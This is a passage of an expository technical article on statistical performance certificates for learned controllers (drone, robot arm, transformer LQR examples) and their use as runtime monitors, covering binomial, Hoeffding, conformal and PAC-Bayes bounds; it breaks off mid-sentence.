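# Data-driven performance certificates for learned controllers and their use as runtime monitors

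## What a performance certificate says, and what an alarm means

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into commands for it, as in a thermostat or an aircraft's autopilot. Engineers traditionally derive the rule from a mathematical model of the system, which also lets them prove how the controlled system will behave. A learned controller is produced by training. It is often a neural network that imitates human demonstrations or improves by trial and error, and it usually has no such proof. A performance certificate is a statement, based on records of the controller's runs, that it will meet a given standard with a stated probability and under stated assumptions. A runtime monitor is a procedure that checks the system in operation and raises an alarm by a fixed rule. A certificate can supply that rule, because if results occur that are very unlikely under the certificate,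 something has probably gone wrong.

### The closed loop and a drone in a cluttered room

A controller and the system it controls affect each other, so neither can be judged alone. A network that copies an expert pilot with a tiny average error can still fly an aircraft into a wall, because each small error changes the next camera image. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, write the system as $\dot x = f(x,u)$, where $x$ is the state (position and speed, say) and $u$ is the command. Substituting the controller $u=\pi(x)$ gives the closed loop, $\dot x = f(x,\pi(x))$, and a certificate applies to this closed loop.

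Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, supply an example that will serve wherever a simple case helps. A small drone has to cross a cluttered room that it has never seen. A neural network receives a depth image of 50 by 50 pixels and chooses among pre-recorded manoeuvres. One crossing is an episode (also a run or trajectory). Afterwards the depth sensor gives the smallest distance $d_{\min}$ to any obstacle, and the cost of the episode is

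$$C_E(\pi)=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{d_{\min}}{500\text{ mm}}\right).$$

The penalty is 0 for a crossing with 500 mm of clearance, 0.5 for one with 250 mm, and 1 for a collision. The environment, $E$, is everything outside the drone, including the obstacles and any wind.

Reducing a whole flight to one number discards a lot of information. However, *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (2019) points out that deciding whether a controller behaves acceptably on every possible trajectory is generally intractable when the system is nonlinear and uncertain. Anyone with a simulator or a test room can collect one number per finite run, and often that number is just a yes or no. For the drone, an episode counts as bad if its cost is above 0.5.

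### The parts of a certificate

A certificate for the drone might then read:

$$\Pr_{\text{test flights}}\Big[\;\Pr_{E\sim\mathcal D}\big(C_E(\pi)>0.5\big)\le \varepsilon\;\Big]\ge 1-\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=0.05,\;\delta=0.01.$$

The property is a clearance of at least 250 mm. The inner probability is the chance that the drone keeps this clearance on its next flight. It comes closer in at most 5% of rooms, and this 5% is the certified failure probability $\varepsilon$. The outer probability concerns the finite batch of test flights used to calculate that bound. A batch with too many easy rooms gives a bound that is too low, and the confidence $1-\delta$ means that this happens with probability at most $\delta$. If a hundred teams each gathered fresh flights and did the same calculation, on average at most about one would hold a false certificate, and that team could not tell that it was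 false.

The certificate covers only rooms drawn from $\mathcal D$, the distribution that produces them. This distribution doesn't have to be written down, and Farid and colleagues assume no knowledge of it beyond the sample. The certificate also applies only to the exact controller $\pi$. Retraining the network or moving the camera changes the closed loop, so the old flights are records of a different system.

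The $\varepsilon$ in the certificate above also does not apply to each room individually. If 4% of the rooms in $\mathcal D$ have glass doors and the drone hits every glass door, the certificate can still be true.

Certificates come in three forms. The first is a bound on a number, such as the drone's failure rate. Farid and colleagues bound the average cost instead. For a robot arm trained on 500 simulated mugs, they certified an average failure rate of at most 0.1 with $\delta=0.01$. The second form is the certificate function, a function of the state whose behaviour at every step implies something about the whole run. The best-known kinds are Lyapunov functions, which resemble an energy that keeps falling until the system settles, and barrier functions, which keep the state out of an unsafe region. If the step condition holds at every state, the conclusion is a theorem, and Dawson and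 colleagues need no $\varepsilon$. If someone has checked the condition only at sampled states, the guarantee is again probabilistic. The third form is a threshold on some score of the run, chosen so that a normal run seldom exceeds it. Choosing this threshold without knowing the distribution of the scores requires an assumption about the data.

### Why the data are whole episodes

Textbooks usually assume that test rooms are drawn independently from $\mathcal D$, but a weaker assumption, exchangeability, is often enough. Data are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes, meaning that $(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$ and $(Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(n)})$ have the same distribution for every reordering $\sigma$. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024)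 gives sampling without replacement as another example. Suppose testers pick 50 of a building's 200 rooms at random, never the same one twice. The picks are not independent, because a used room cannot come up again, but they are exchangeable, because every order of them is equally likely.

That is all conformal prediction needs. Take 99 past flights and give each a score, such as its cost. If a new flight is exchangeable with them and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. It therefore lands above the 95th smallest of the old scores with probability 5%, whatever the distribution looks like. In the general rule, which Pang and Margellos (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error*, apply to whole trajectories, the threshold is the $p$-th smallest of $N$ scores with

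$$p=\lceil(1-\varepsilon)(N+1)\rceil .$$

For $\varepsilon=0.05$ this takes at least 19 runs; with fewer, $p$ is larger than $N$ and no threshold exists. There is no separate $\delta$. The 5% is an average over random draws of both the old flights and the new one, so a particular batch of 99 may well give a threshold that new flights exceed 7% of the time.

The steps of a single flight are not independent data points, because a drone's position at each step depends on its position at the step before. They are not exchangeable either, since shuffling them would produce a motion that no drone can perform. *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that samples within one trajectory of a dynamical system have neither property. Many methods for dependent data assume a strictly stationary process, one whose statistics never change over time, but the same paper notes that even a stable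 linear system with Gaussian noise can violate that assumption. The common solution is to start many episodes independently and count each as one data point, so 99 flights of 300 steps give 99 data points, not 29,700. Pang and Margellos assume exchangeability only between trajectories and allow any correlation between the steps within each.

Whole episodes can also violate the assumption. Testers may fly the easy rooms first, a battery may age over the week, or the controller may keep learning between flights. Reusing training data can violate it too, because a network makes smaller errors on examples it has already fitted. Pang and Margellos therefore exclude training examples from the data used to set the threshold.

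### What an alarm is evidence of

A false alarm occurs when the monitor raises an alarm while the certified condition still holds, and the false-alarm level $\alpha$ is the largest probability of a false alarm. The monitor misses a failure if the condition has failed and it raises no alarm. The detection delay is the number of steps or episodes between the onset of the violation and the alarm.

These quantities are meaningful only if the unit being counted is stated. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, counts whole runs. The monitor is correct if it warns at any step of a run that later fails, or if it never warns during a run that succeeds. The second requirement is strict, because a monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step would, if the steps were independent, raise a false alarm in 63% of successful 100-step runs. Agia therefore sets the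 threshold using whole successful runs, which limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new run of the same kind. There is no such limit for missed failures, because successful runs carry no information about how failing runs score. Agia notes that a guarantee of detection would also need data from failures.

A single bad episode does not violate a certified failure rate. A bound of $\varepsilon=0.05$, for example, allows an average of one near miss in twenty flights. If the flights are independent and the true rate is 5%, two or more near misses occur in 26% of batches of twenty, and four or more in only 1.6%. So an operator who checks the count only once, after the twentieth flight, and raises the alarm if it is four or more has a false-alarm level of 1.6% plus $\delta$, the chance that the certificate was wrong from the start. The monitor of Farid and colleagues has a similar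 structure. It compares the average cost of new episodes with the certified bound, and its false-alarm rate is at most the sum of two terms, one for an unlucky training set and one for unlucky test episodes.

The certificate implies that bad episodes are rare if its assumptions hold, so a fourth near miss means that, barring bad luck, one of those assumptions has failed. The distribution of rooms may have changed, the controller may be different (for example, because someone loaded the wrong weights), the flights may not be independent, or the sensor that measures the cost may be faulty. The number of near misses doesn't show which. Farid and colleagues flew a real drone through fan-generated wind of up to about 5 m/s, with the obstacles placed as in training. The depth image contained no trace of the wind, so a check of the network's inputs would have found nothing odd. Their monitor detected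 a shift at full fan speed from the costs of ten flights, but those costs didn't identify the wind as the cause.

This kind of monitor is also insensitive to harmless changes, which is mostly an advantage. In one simulated test, a drone flew through rooms with four randomly placed obstacles, and its average cost was almost the same as in training. The cost-based monitor flagged 0.1% of the test sets, while two standard detectors that use the network's outputs flagged 100% and 98.6%.

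The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence than an alarm. If the drone's true failure rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the rule of four in twenty fires in only 13% of batches. In real trials, when Farid and colleagues narrowed the gaps between the obstacles, ten flights gave a score of 0.81, short of the 0.95 that counted as detection in their grasping trials. They therefore test for safety separately. Their monitor can declare the new environments worse than the training ones or no worse, and it returns "unknown" when the data support neither verdict. Its guarantee against false negatives covers wrong declarations of "no worse". An "unknown" in a more dangerous environment does not count as an error, so an operator who reads "unknown" as "all clear" has no guarantee.

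### Control loops and their benchmarks since 1989

The process industries faced a version of this problem long before neural networks. According to *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022), one control engineer in a refinery or chemical plant looks after 400 to 500 control loops, far too many to test by experiment. Harris (1989), in *Assessment of control loop performance*, showed that the records of routine operation are enough to estimate the best performance any controller could reach. The trick lies in the delay. If a command takes $b$ sampling periods to affect the output, no feedback can undo what a disturbance does in the meantime. Write the output's deviation from target as $y_t=a_t+\psi_1a_{t-1}+\psi_2a_{t-2}+\cdots$, where the $a_t$ are independent random shocks of variance $\sigma_a^2$. The terms up to $\psi_{b-1}$ are the same under every feedback controller,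 which gives a floor for the variance and an index of the distance from it:

$$\sigma_{mv}^2=(1+\psi_1^2+\cdots+\psi_{b-1}^2)\,\sigma_a^2,\qquad \eta=1-\frac{\sigma_{mv}^2}{\sigma_y^2}.$$

An engineer who knows the delay can fit a time-series model to the plant's log and calculate both. With $b=2$ and coefficients 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the floor is 1.64 and the actual variance is 2.09 (in units of $\sigma_a^2$). This gives $\eta\approx0.22$, so a perfect controller would remove about a fifth of the variance.

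Harris and Seppala, in *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques*, trace interest in such analysis to papers from 1967 and 1978 and describe how the index became one of several tools in commercial monitoring packages. They also describe its limits. A loop can score a perfect 0 and still vary too much for the product, in which case the process itself has to change. A poor score indicates that control could be improved, but someone must still find the cause. Tang (2025), in *Learning the Integral Quadratic Constraints on Plant-Model Mismatch*, likewise treats identifying how plant and model differ as a step that comes after poor performance is found. The argument fails for some nonlinear processes because their floor depends on the controller.

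Harris's benchmark depends on the process, not the controller, so an engineer can retune the controller and keep the benchmark. Learned controllers tend to be nonlinear, and for them we lose both the formula and this kind of benchmark. Nobody can calculate from flight records the lowest cost that any controller could achieve in unseen rooms. The standard has to come from outside, like the 250 mm, or from the same controller's past behaviour, and in both cases the evidence no longer applies once the controller changes. The distribution of operating conditions also matters more. Agia lists lighting, the shape of objects and the phrasing of instructions among the things that can disrupt current robot policies.

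Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, give an example of the industrial tradition after this change. Their controller plans the supply temperature of a simulated district heating network, using a neural network that predicts the system's response. The benchmark is 35 days of acceptable operation, summarised by eight features over 12-hour windows: the means and variances of efficiency, cost, constraint violations and demand. The monitor computes how far a new window $z$ lies from the old ones, $T^2=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$, where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are their mean and covariance, and reacts when $T^2$ exceeds 15.51. If the features were normally distributed, 95% of acceptable windows would stay below that value. The features are not quite normal, and Mallick and colleagues call the threshold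 an informed heuristic. A threshold based on ranked scores would not assume normality, but it would still need exchangeable data, and overlapping windows from one 35-day record are unlikely to be exchangeable. Whole days are more plausible, since the simulation rescales the heat demand at random each day. With one score per day and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the formula sets the threshold at the highest of the 35 scores.

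## Certifying a fixed controller from test episodes

The simplest case is a fixed controller tested on new episodes. Each episode starts from an independent draw of the environment, and none was used to train or choose the controller. The test then requires no knowledge of how the controller works internally. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test controllers that a vendor supplies only as a remote service, where the buyer can send observations and receive commands but can't see the network.

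### Counting bad episodes

The tester first decides what makes an episode bad. For the drone, it is still a clearance of less than 250 mm. A poor choice can make the later results misleading. In tests by GS and colleagues, one simulated ant-like robot failed its task in only 1.5% of 10,000 episodes but exceeded its safety budget in 99.8% of them. They therefore count an episode as bad if the robot fails its task or exceeds its safety budget.

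Let $p$ be the unknown probability of a bad episode. The number $K$ of bad ones among $n$ independent episodes has a binomial distribution:

$$\Pr_p(K\le k)=\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

Suppose the drone has 4 near misses in 200 flights. The observed rate is 2%, but a drone with a true rate of 5% could also produce this result by chance. By the formula, the probability of 4 or fewer near misses is 2.6% for $p=0.05$ and lower for any higher rate. This 2.6% is the p-value for the hypothesis that the true rate is 5% or more, meaning the highest probability of a result at least this good if the hypothesis is true. *Learn then Test* (2021) gives the general requirement that, if the hypothesis is true, the p-value must be at most $u$ with probability at most $u$, for every $u$ between 0 and 1. A tester who certifies the drone only when the p-value is at most $\delta$ therefore has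 at most a probability $\delta$ of certifying a drone whose true rate is 5% or more.

Repeating the test for every possible rate turns it into a bound. After 4 near misses in 200 flights, all rates above about 4.5% have p-values below 0.05, so the tester can rule them out with 95% confidence. The bound $\bar p$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\bar p^{\,j}(1-\bar p)^{n-j}=\delta .$$

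Clopper and Pearson published this bound in 1934. If the true rate is $p$, the bound falls below $p$ only when the count $k$ is so low that $\Pr_p(K\le k)<\delta$, and counts that low have a total probability below $\delta$. This proof works for any number of episodes. The common textbook interval, which adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed rate, relies on a normal approximation that is inaccurate for rare failures. With no observed near misses, its width is zero, so five clean flights would give an upper bound of zero on the near-miss rate.

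If there are no bad episodes at all, the equation becomes $(1-\bar p)^n=\delta$, and the number of episodes needed to certify a rate $\varepsilon$ is

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} .$$

At 95% confidence, 59 failure-free episodes certify a failure rate of at most 5%, and 299 certify at most 1%. Quality engineers call the formula behind these numbers the success run theorem, and Quality Digest gives the same figure of 59 for samples of a manufactured product. Confidence and reliability (one minus the failure rate) are easy to mix up. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010) calculates that 29 failure-free runs show 90% reliability with 95% confidence, but its summary says they show 95% reliability with 90% confidence, which takes 45 runs.

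A tester can also allow some failures in exchange for more flights. For $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$ the rule works out as follows, with the chance of passing for a drone exactly at the limit and for a better one:

| Flights | Near misses allowed | A drone with a 5% rate passes | A drone with a 2% rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 30% |
| 100 | 1 | 3.7% | 40% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.6% | 63% |
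| 300 | 8 | 3.4% | 85% |

The 59-flight test is short, but it rejects an acceptable drone 70% of the time. Controllers close to the limit need far more data. GS and colleagues calculate that, at 90% confidence, a controller with 100 failures can be certified at 5% only if it was tested for at least 2,275 episodes. A test can also have too few runs for any controller to pass. In Collins's example, establishing a failure rate below 3% at 99% confidence takes at least 152 runs, because even 100 runs without a failure give a p-value of 0.048.

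The tester has to fix the number of flights in advance. GS and colleagues suggest adding flights only when the early results look promising, but their bound doesn't cover this. Suppose a tester passes a drone if its first 59 flights are clean, and otherwise flies 41 more and passes it if there was only one near miss in all 100. A drone with a 5% near-miss rate would pass with probability 6.7%, although the 59-flight and 100-flight tests each look valid on their own.

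The third column of the table stays below 5% because near misses are counted in whole numbers. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) closes this gap by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. The resulting bound is always tighter than Clopper and Pearson's, noticeably so for small samples, but two testers with identical records can get different bounds.

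The confidence level also doesn't measure what share of the certified controllers are good. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) proves that if a test accepts a system whenever its bound meets the limit, the probability of accepting a bad system is at most $\delta$. If 95 of 100 submitted drones have a 5% failure rate and the other five are perfect, the 59-flight test passes on average 4.6 of the 95 and all five perfect ones, so nearly half of the certified drones are no better than the limit.

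### Bounding the average cost

Counting near misses treats a collision the same as a pass at 249 mm. The average cost uses more of the information. For independent costs between 0 and 1 with observed average $\hat C$, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the true mean $\mu$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mu\le\hat C+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With 200 flights and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 0.087, so an observed average of 0.12 certifies a mean of at most 0.207. Halving the margin requires four times as many flights, and a margin of 0.01 requires about 15,000. The same inequality yields a p-value, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) include in their tutorial, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. For the hypothesis that the mean exceeds a limit $c$, the p-value is $e^{-2n(c-\hat C)^2}$ when $\hat C<c$.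 With $c=0.2$, the drone's p-value is 0.077, which is above $\delta$, so these flights narrowly fail to certify a mean of at most 0.2.

Hoeffding's bound uses the range of possible costs and ignores how much the costs vary within it. For the 4 near misses in 200 flights, with each near miss given a cost of 1, it certifies a rate of at most 10.7%, while the binomial bound gives 4.5%. When the range is wide, Hoeffding's bound is too loose to be useful. In a simulated navigation task, GS and colleagues measured a mean reward of 21.72 over 10,000 episodes but obtained a certified lower bound of −278.27. The gap of 300 corresponds to a possible reward range of about 20,000. From the same episodes, the binomial method bounded the failure rate at 3.28%, close to the observed 2.87%. For costs between 0 and 1, *Learn then Test* recommends a hybrid of Hoeffding's and Bentkus's inequalities.

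### Setting the threshold from the data

Both bounds start from a standard and certify how well the controller meets it. Split conformal prediction starts from the probability and finds the standard. For the drone and a 95% threshold it has four steps:

1. Choose the score without looking at the flights that will set the threshold. Here it is simply the cost. If the score depends on a trained predictor, other flights have to supply the training data, and this division is the "split".
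2. Make 99 new flights and record their costs.
3. Sort the costs. Suppose the six highest are 0.36, 0.38, 0.41, 0.47, 0.55 and 0.72.
4. Calculate the rank, $\lceil0.95\times100\rceil=95$, and take the 95th smallest cost, 0.38, as the threshold.

A cost of 0.38 means a clearance of 310 mm, so the next flight has a 95% probability of keeping at least that clearance. Only 4 of the 99 old costs (4.04%) lie above the threshold, rather than 5%, because the new flight's cost may itself be among the five highest of the hundred costs. Ties between costs can only raise the 95% probability.

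This 95% is an average over possible datasets, so the threshold from any one dataset may be too low. The coverage of a threshold is the probability that a new flight stays at or below it. If the flights are independent and the costs have a continuous distribution, coverage varies across datasets according to a Beta(95, 5) distribution, with mean 0.95 and standard deviation $\sqrt{0.05\times0.95/101}\approx0.02$. The true coverage is below 95% in 44% of datasets and below 90% in 2.5%. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes, the usual guarantee fixes only the mean of this distribution, and the lower tail shows how often coverage is low. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration episodes (the ones that set the threshold) for most purposes.

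To get a guarantee for the dataset in hand, the tester picks a higher rank. The $r$-th smallest of $n$ costs has coverage below $1-\varepsilon$ with probability $\Pr(K\le n-r)$, where $K$ is binomial with $n$ trials and rate $\varepsilon$. This is the p-value from the counting test, with costs above the threshold counted as near misses. For $n=99$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, keeping this probability at or below $\delta$ allows only one cost above the threshold, so the threshold moves from the 95th to the 98th smallest cost. In the example, this raises the threshold from 0.38 to 0.55 and lowers the certified clearance from 310 to 225 mm. With 59 flights, the threshold would be the highest cost.

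This stronger guarantee requires the episodes to be independent, not just exchangeable. For example, suppose a drone has flown through 99 of a building's 100 rooms in random order, and the cost depends only on the room. The last room's cost exceeds the threshold in 5% of the possible orders. Once the 99 flights are over, though, the last room is fixed and its cost either exceeds the threshold or doesn't, so the coverage is zero for those 5% of orders.

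### Twenty-eight linear systems

In September 2026, Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, combined a threshold from data with a binomial test of that threshold. Their controller is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and it imitates the optimal solution of the linear-quadratic problem

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t,\qquad J=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t\right).$$

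The matrices $Q$ and $R$ weight deviations and control effort in the total cost. Textbook theory gives the best command, $u_t=-K^\star x_t$, and its total cost, $x_0^\top Px_0$, where $P$ solves a known matrix equation. The transformer receives the recent states, $Q$ and $R$, but not $A$ or $B$.

Because the optimum is known, the tester can calculate exactly what the network's errors cost. Let $e_t=u_t+K^\star x_t$ be the difference between its command and the best one. Over $\tau$ steps the cost is

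$$J_\tau=x_0^\top Px_0-x_\tau^\top Px_\tau+\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}e_t^\top We_t,\qquad W=R+B^\top PB .$$

In the one-dimensional case with $A=B=Q=R=1$, $P$ is 1.618 and $W$ is 2.618. Starting from $x_0=1$, a single error of 0.1 adds 0.026 to an optimal cost of 1.618, or 1.6%. Bin Mohaya and colleagues score each run by this relative excess, summed over 500 steps:

$$X=\frac{\sum_{t=0}^{499}e_t^\top We_t}{x_0^\top Px_0}.$$

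The middle term in the formula for $J_\tau$ can only lower the cost, so over any period of up to 500 steps the controller's cost is at most $1+X$ times the optimum.

For each of 28 simulated systems, the threshold was the largest excess in 200 calibration runs, and it was tested by counting how many of 1,000 new runs exceeded it. The initial state and one of nine price settings were drawn separately for each run, and the physical parameters varied by up to 10%. Thirteen of the systems each used a copy of the network fine-tuned for that system. The three hardest of these had extra fine-tuning, which finished before the calibration runs began.

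Each binomial bound on the chance of exceeding the threshold was at most 3.1% at 95% confidence. That confidence applies to each certificate separately, so on average up to 1.4 of the 28 could be wrong. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of certificates. The chance that any of them is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is then at most 5%. The correction raises the bounds only slightly, to below 3.8%, because the binomial bound grows slowly as $\delta$ shrinks.

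A low violation probability doesn't make a controller good, because the threshold may be high. These are five of the systems, with excess costs relative to the optimum:

| System | Certified excess cost | Violations in 1,000 runs | Bound on violation probability (95%) | Median excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 0.00048% | 16 | 2.4% | 0.00011% | 0.00054% |
| Simple pendulum | 2.0% | 2 | 0.6% | 0.07% | 5.6% |
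| Fluid tank | 9.6% | 10 | 1.7% | 0.23% | 130% |
| Segway | 600% | 1 | 0.5% | 13% | 1,500% |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,100% | 6 | 1.2% | 4.4% | 6,200% |

Twenty of the 28 systems have a certified excess cost below 10%, and nine have one below 1%. For the inverted pendulum, the certificate allows twelve times the optimal cost, although a typical run is within 5% of the optimum. The worst calibration run sets the threshold, so a few bad starts can raise it far above the typical cost. For the fluid tank, the certificate limits how often the excess cost is above 9.6% but not how large it can be, and one run more than doubled the optimal cost.

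The certificate covers only the first 500 steps because the test runs stopped there. A slow drift or a growing oscillation could begin later, and the excess $X$ would not reflect it. Bin Mohaya and colleagues can extend the guarantee to infinite time only by switching to the optimal controller at or before step 500, since theory gives the remaining cost under that controller. Switching requires knowing $A$ and $B$, which the transformer was meant to do without. On 24 of the systems, the median remaining optimal cost at step 500 was below 1% of the initial optimal cost, so little was left to control in a typical run. The remaining share was larger on the four slowest systems.

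### Rare failures, updates and reused flights

Certifying a failure rate below $\varepsilon$ at 95% confidence takes roughly $3/\varepsilon$ episodes with no failures. For a drone, a rate of one in a thousand takes 2,995 flights, and one in a million takes about three million, which is almost six years of continuous flying at a minute per flight. A better formula can't reduce this number much, because a drone that fails once in a million flights on average still has a 5% chance of completing all three million without a failure. Certifying such low rates with fewer flights requires information beyond the pass-or-fail record, such as a model of the system.

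Updating the controller resets the count of clean flights to zero. If a company updates its drone weekly and wants 95% confidence that all 52 of a year's certificates are correct, the Bonferroni correction raises the requirement for each version from 59 clean flights to 136.

Data that helped to choose the controller can't certify it in this way either. If ten drones each have a true failure rate of 5% and make 59 flights, the chance that at least one has a clean record is 39%. A team that picks this drone for its record can't use the same record as a certificate, because the record is due to luck. Conformal thresholds have the same problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues ask readers, as an exercise, to explain why the guarantee fails if someone uses the calibration data to choose the better of two predictors.

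One solution is to correct for the choice by using $\delta/10$ for each drone. This raises the required number of clean flights to 104 per drone, and the team may then choose whichever drone it likes. Testing the candidates in an order fixed beforehand can avoid dividing $\delta$. The other solution is to choose first and then test on new episodes. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) makes its final decisions on new scenarios and corrects for the number of policies that reach this stage. A policy passes if its success rate is at most five percentage points below that of a reference policy with full information, with 95% confidence that this holds jointly for all policies that pass. New episodes are hard to collect on real hardware, so some bounds instead account for training on the same data, which makes the margin wider.

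## Bounds that allow for training on the same data

A controller nearly always does better on its training episodes than on new ones, because part of its training result is luck, as with the drone picked for its clean record. *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* (Herceg, 2026) shows how badly such a controller can do on new episodes. The task was to hold a mass at a point on a line despite random disturbances, using a controller with 110 adjustable parameters. Herceg chose the parameters that minimised the average cost over 10 recorded disturbance sequences. On 5,000 new sequences, the average cost was 164, while a good controller for this task averages about 3.2. With 400 recorded sequences, the same procedure reached 3.19.

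Holding some episodes back for testing avoids the problem but leaves fewer for training. PAC-Bayes bounds use every episode for both training and testing, but give a wider margin. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard form of guarantee in learning theory, and Bayes refers to the prior and posterior distributions of Bayesian statistics.

### Dividing δ among the controllers

A tester who chooses among ten drones can use $\delta/10$ for each, but the shares don't have to be equal. Suppose the tester gives every candidate controller $\pi$ a weight $P_0(\pi)$ before seeing any data, with weights that add up to 1, and allows it the error probability $\delta P_0(\pi)$. Write $C_S(\pi)$ for its average cost in $m$ training rooms and $C_{\mathcal D}(\pi)$ for its true average cost. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

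$$C_{\mathcal D}(\pi)\le C_S(\pi)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P_0(\pi)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2m}} .$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this holds for all the controllers at once, so it holds for whichever one training picks. The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates. For 10,000 rooms and $\delta=0.01$, it is 0.015 for a single controller, 0.024 for a thousand equally weighted ones and 0.030 for a million.

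The weights of a neural network vary continuously, so there are infinitely many candidates and each one has a share of zero. PAC-Bayes bounds therefore work with probability distributions over controllers. The prior $P_0$ is fixed before the data arrive. Training produces a posterior $P$, which might be a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The posterior need not come from Bayes' rule. Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, point out that Bayes' rule would be useless here, because the disturbances in the data are equally probable under every controller. Their posterior instead favours controllers with a low cost on the data.

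One such bound has a short proof. For any fixed controller with costs between 0 and 1, and any $\lambda>0$ chosen in advance,

$$\mathbb E_S\left[e^{\lambda(C_{\mathcal D}(\pi)-C_S(\pi))-\lambda^2/8m}\right]\le1 .$$

This is the fact behind Hoeffding's inequality. It stays true after averaging over controllers drawn from the prior, since the prior doesn't depend on the data. To draw from the posterior instead, we multiply the quantity in brackets by $P_0(\pi)/P(\pi)$, and its average is still at most 1. A non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms gives the upper bound of Boroujeni and colleagues:

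$$C_{\mathcal D}(\pi)\le C_S(\pi)+\frac1\lambda\left(\ln\frac{P(\pi)}{P_0(\pi)}+\ln\frac1\delta\right)+\frac{\lambda}{8m}.$$

The first logarithm is the penalty for reusing the data. If training leaves the distribution unchanged, the ratio is 1 and the penalty is zero, because drawing the controller is then equivalent to drawing it before seeing the data. The penalty grows as training concentrates the posterior on controllers that were improbable under the prior.

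### A bound for one sampled controller

Many PAC-Bayes bounds limit only the average cost over the posterior. Suppose the posterior consists of ten equally likely controllers, nine of which never fail and one of which always does. The average failure rate is 10%, but an operator who draws one controller and keeps it has a 10% chance of getting the one that always fails. A monitor based on the average would then raise alarms although the environment had not changed. Farid and colleagues add that checking such a bound in operation requires sampling many controllers, while a robot usually gets one attempt at each new environment. Drawing a new controller before every flight would make the costs comparable with the average again, but engineers generally want to deploy the controller they tested.

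Farid and colleagues therefore use a "derandomised" bound, which covers the one controller that has been drawn:

$$C_{\mathcal D}(\pi)\le\overline C=C_S(\pi)+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\left(D_2+\ln\frac{16\sqrt m}{\delta^3}\right)},\qquad D_2=\ln\,\mathbb E_{\pi\sim P}\,\frac{P(\pi)}{P_0(\pi)} .$$

The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over both the training rooms and the draw of the controller, so $\delta$ includes the chance of drawing a bad controller. The Rényi divergence $D_2$ measures the distance between posterior and prior. For two Gaussians with unit variance, it equals the squared distance between their means. Training minimises the whole right-hand side, so a change to the controller has to lower the training cost by more than it raises the penalty. The proof also requires a deterministic training procedure, which Farid and colleagues obtain by fixing the random seed.

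At zero divergence and $\delta=0.01$, the margin is still 0.033 with 10,000 environments and 0.14 with 500. Moving the centre of the cloud by a distance of 3 raises these margins to 0.039 and 0.17. By comparison, testing a finished controller in 10,000 new environments gives a Hoeffding margin of 0.015.

The divergence would be very large for a network trained from scratch, so the prior must already be good. The prior may depend on data, as long as the bound uses different data. For the drone, Farid and colleagues simulated every pre-recorded manoeuvre in 10,000 rooms, trained the prior to prefer the manoeuvres with the most clearance, and used another 10,000 rooms for the posterior. For the robot arm, they kept all the network weights from earlier work and trained only the distribution of ten numbers that the network takes as an extra input.

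The arm's certificate, an average failure rate of at most 0.1 from 500 mugs, looks impossible at first, since the margin alone is 0.14. The appendix resolves this. The square-root formula is a simplification of a tighter inequality,

$$C_S\ln\frac{C_S}{C_{\mathcal D}}+(1-C_S)\ln\frac{1-C_S}{1-C_{\mathcal D}}\le\frac1m\left(D_2+\ln\frac{16\sqrt m}{\delta^3}\right),$$

and the simplification loses a lot when failures are rare. For 500 mugs and zero divergence the right-hand side is 0.039. An arm that lifted every training mug would then have a certified failure rate of 3.9%, and one that dropped 14 of the 500 would have a certified rate of 10%. Farid and colleagues don't state which formula they used, but only the tighter one can produce 0.1.

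A test set would do at least as well here. If the controller succeeds on all 117 mugs held out from training, the binomial formula also bounds its failure rate at 3.9% with 99% confidence, and 383 of the 500 mugs remain for training. The PAC-Bayes bound is worth using only if training on those 117 mugs would noticeably improve the controller, or if the penalty itself makes training work better.

### From the bound to an alarm

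The detector takes $n$ new episodes with average cost $C_{S'}$ and computes by how much they exceed the bound, $\tau=\max(C_{S'}-\overline C,0)$. If the bound is correct and the new environments are no worse than the old ones, their true average cost is at most $\overline C$. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the probability of such a high average:

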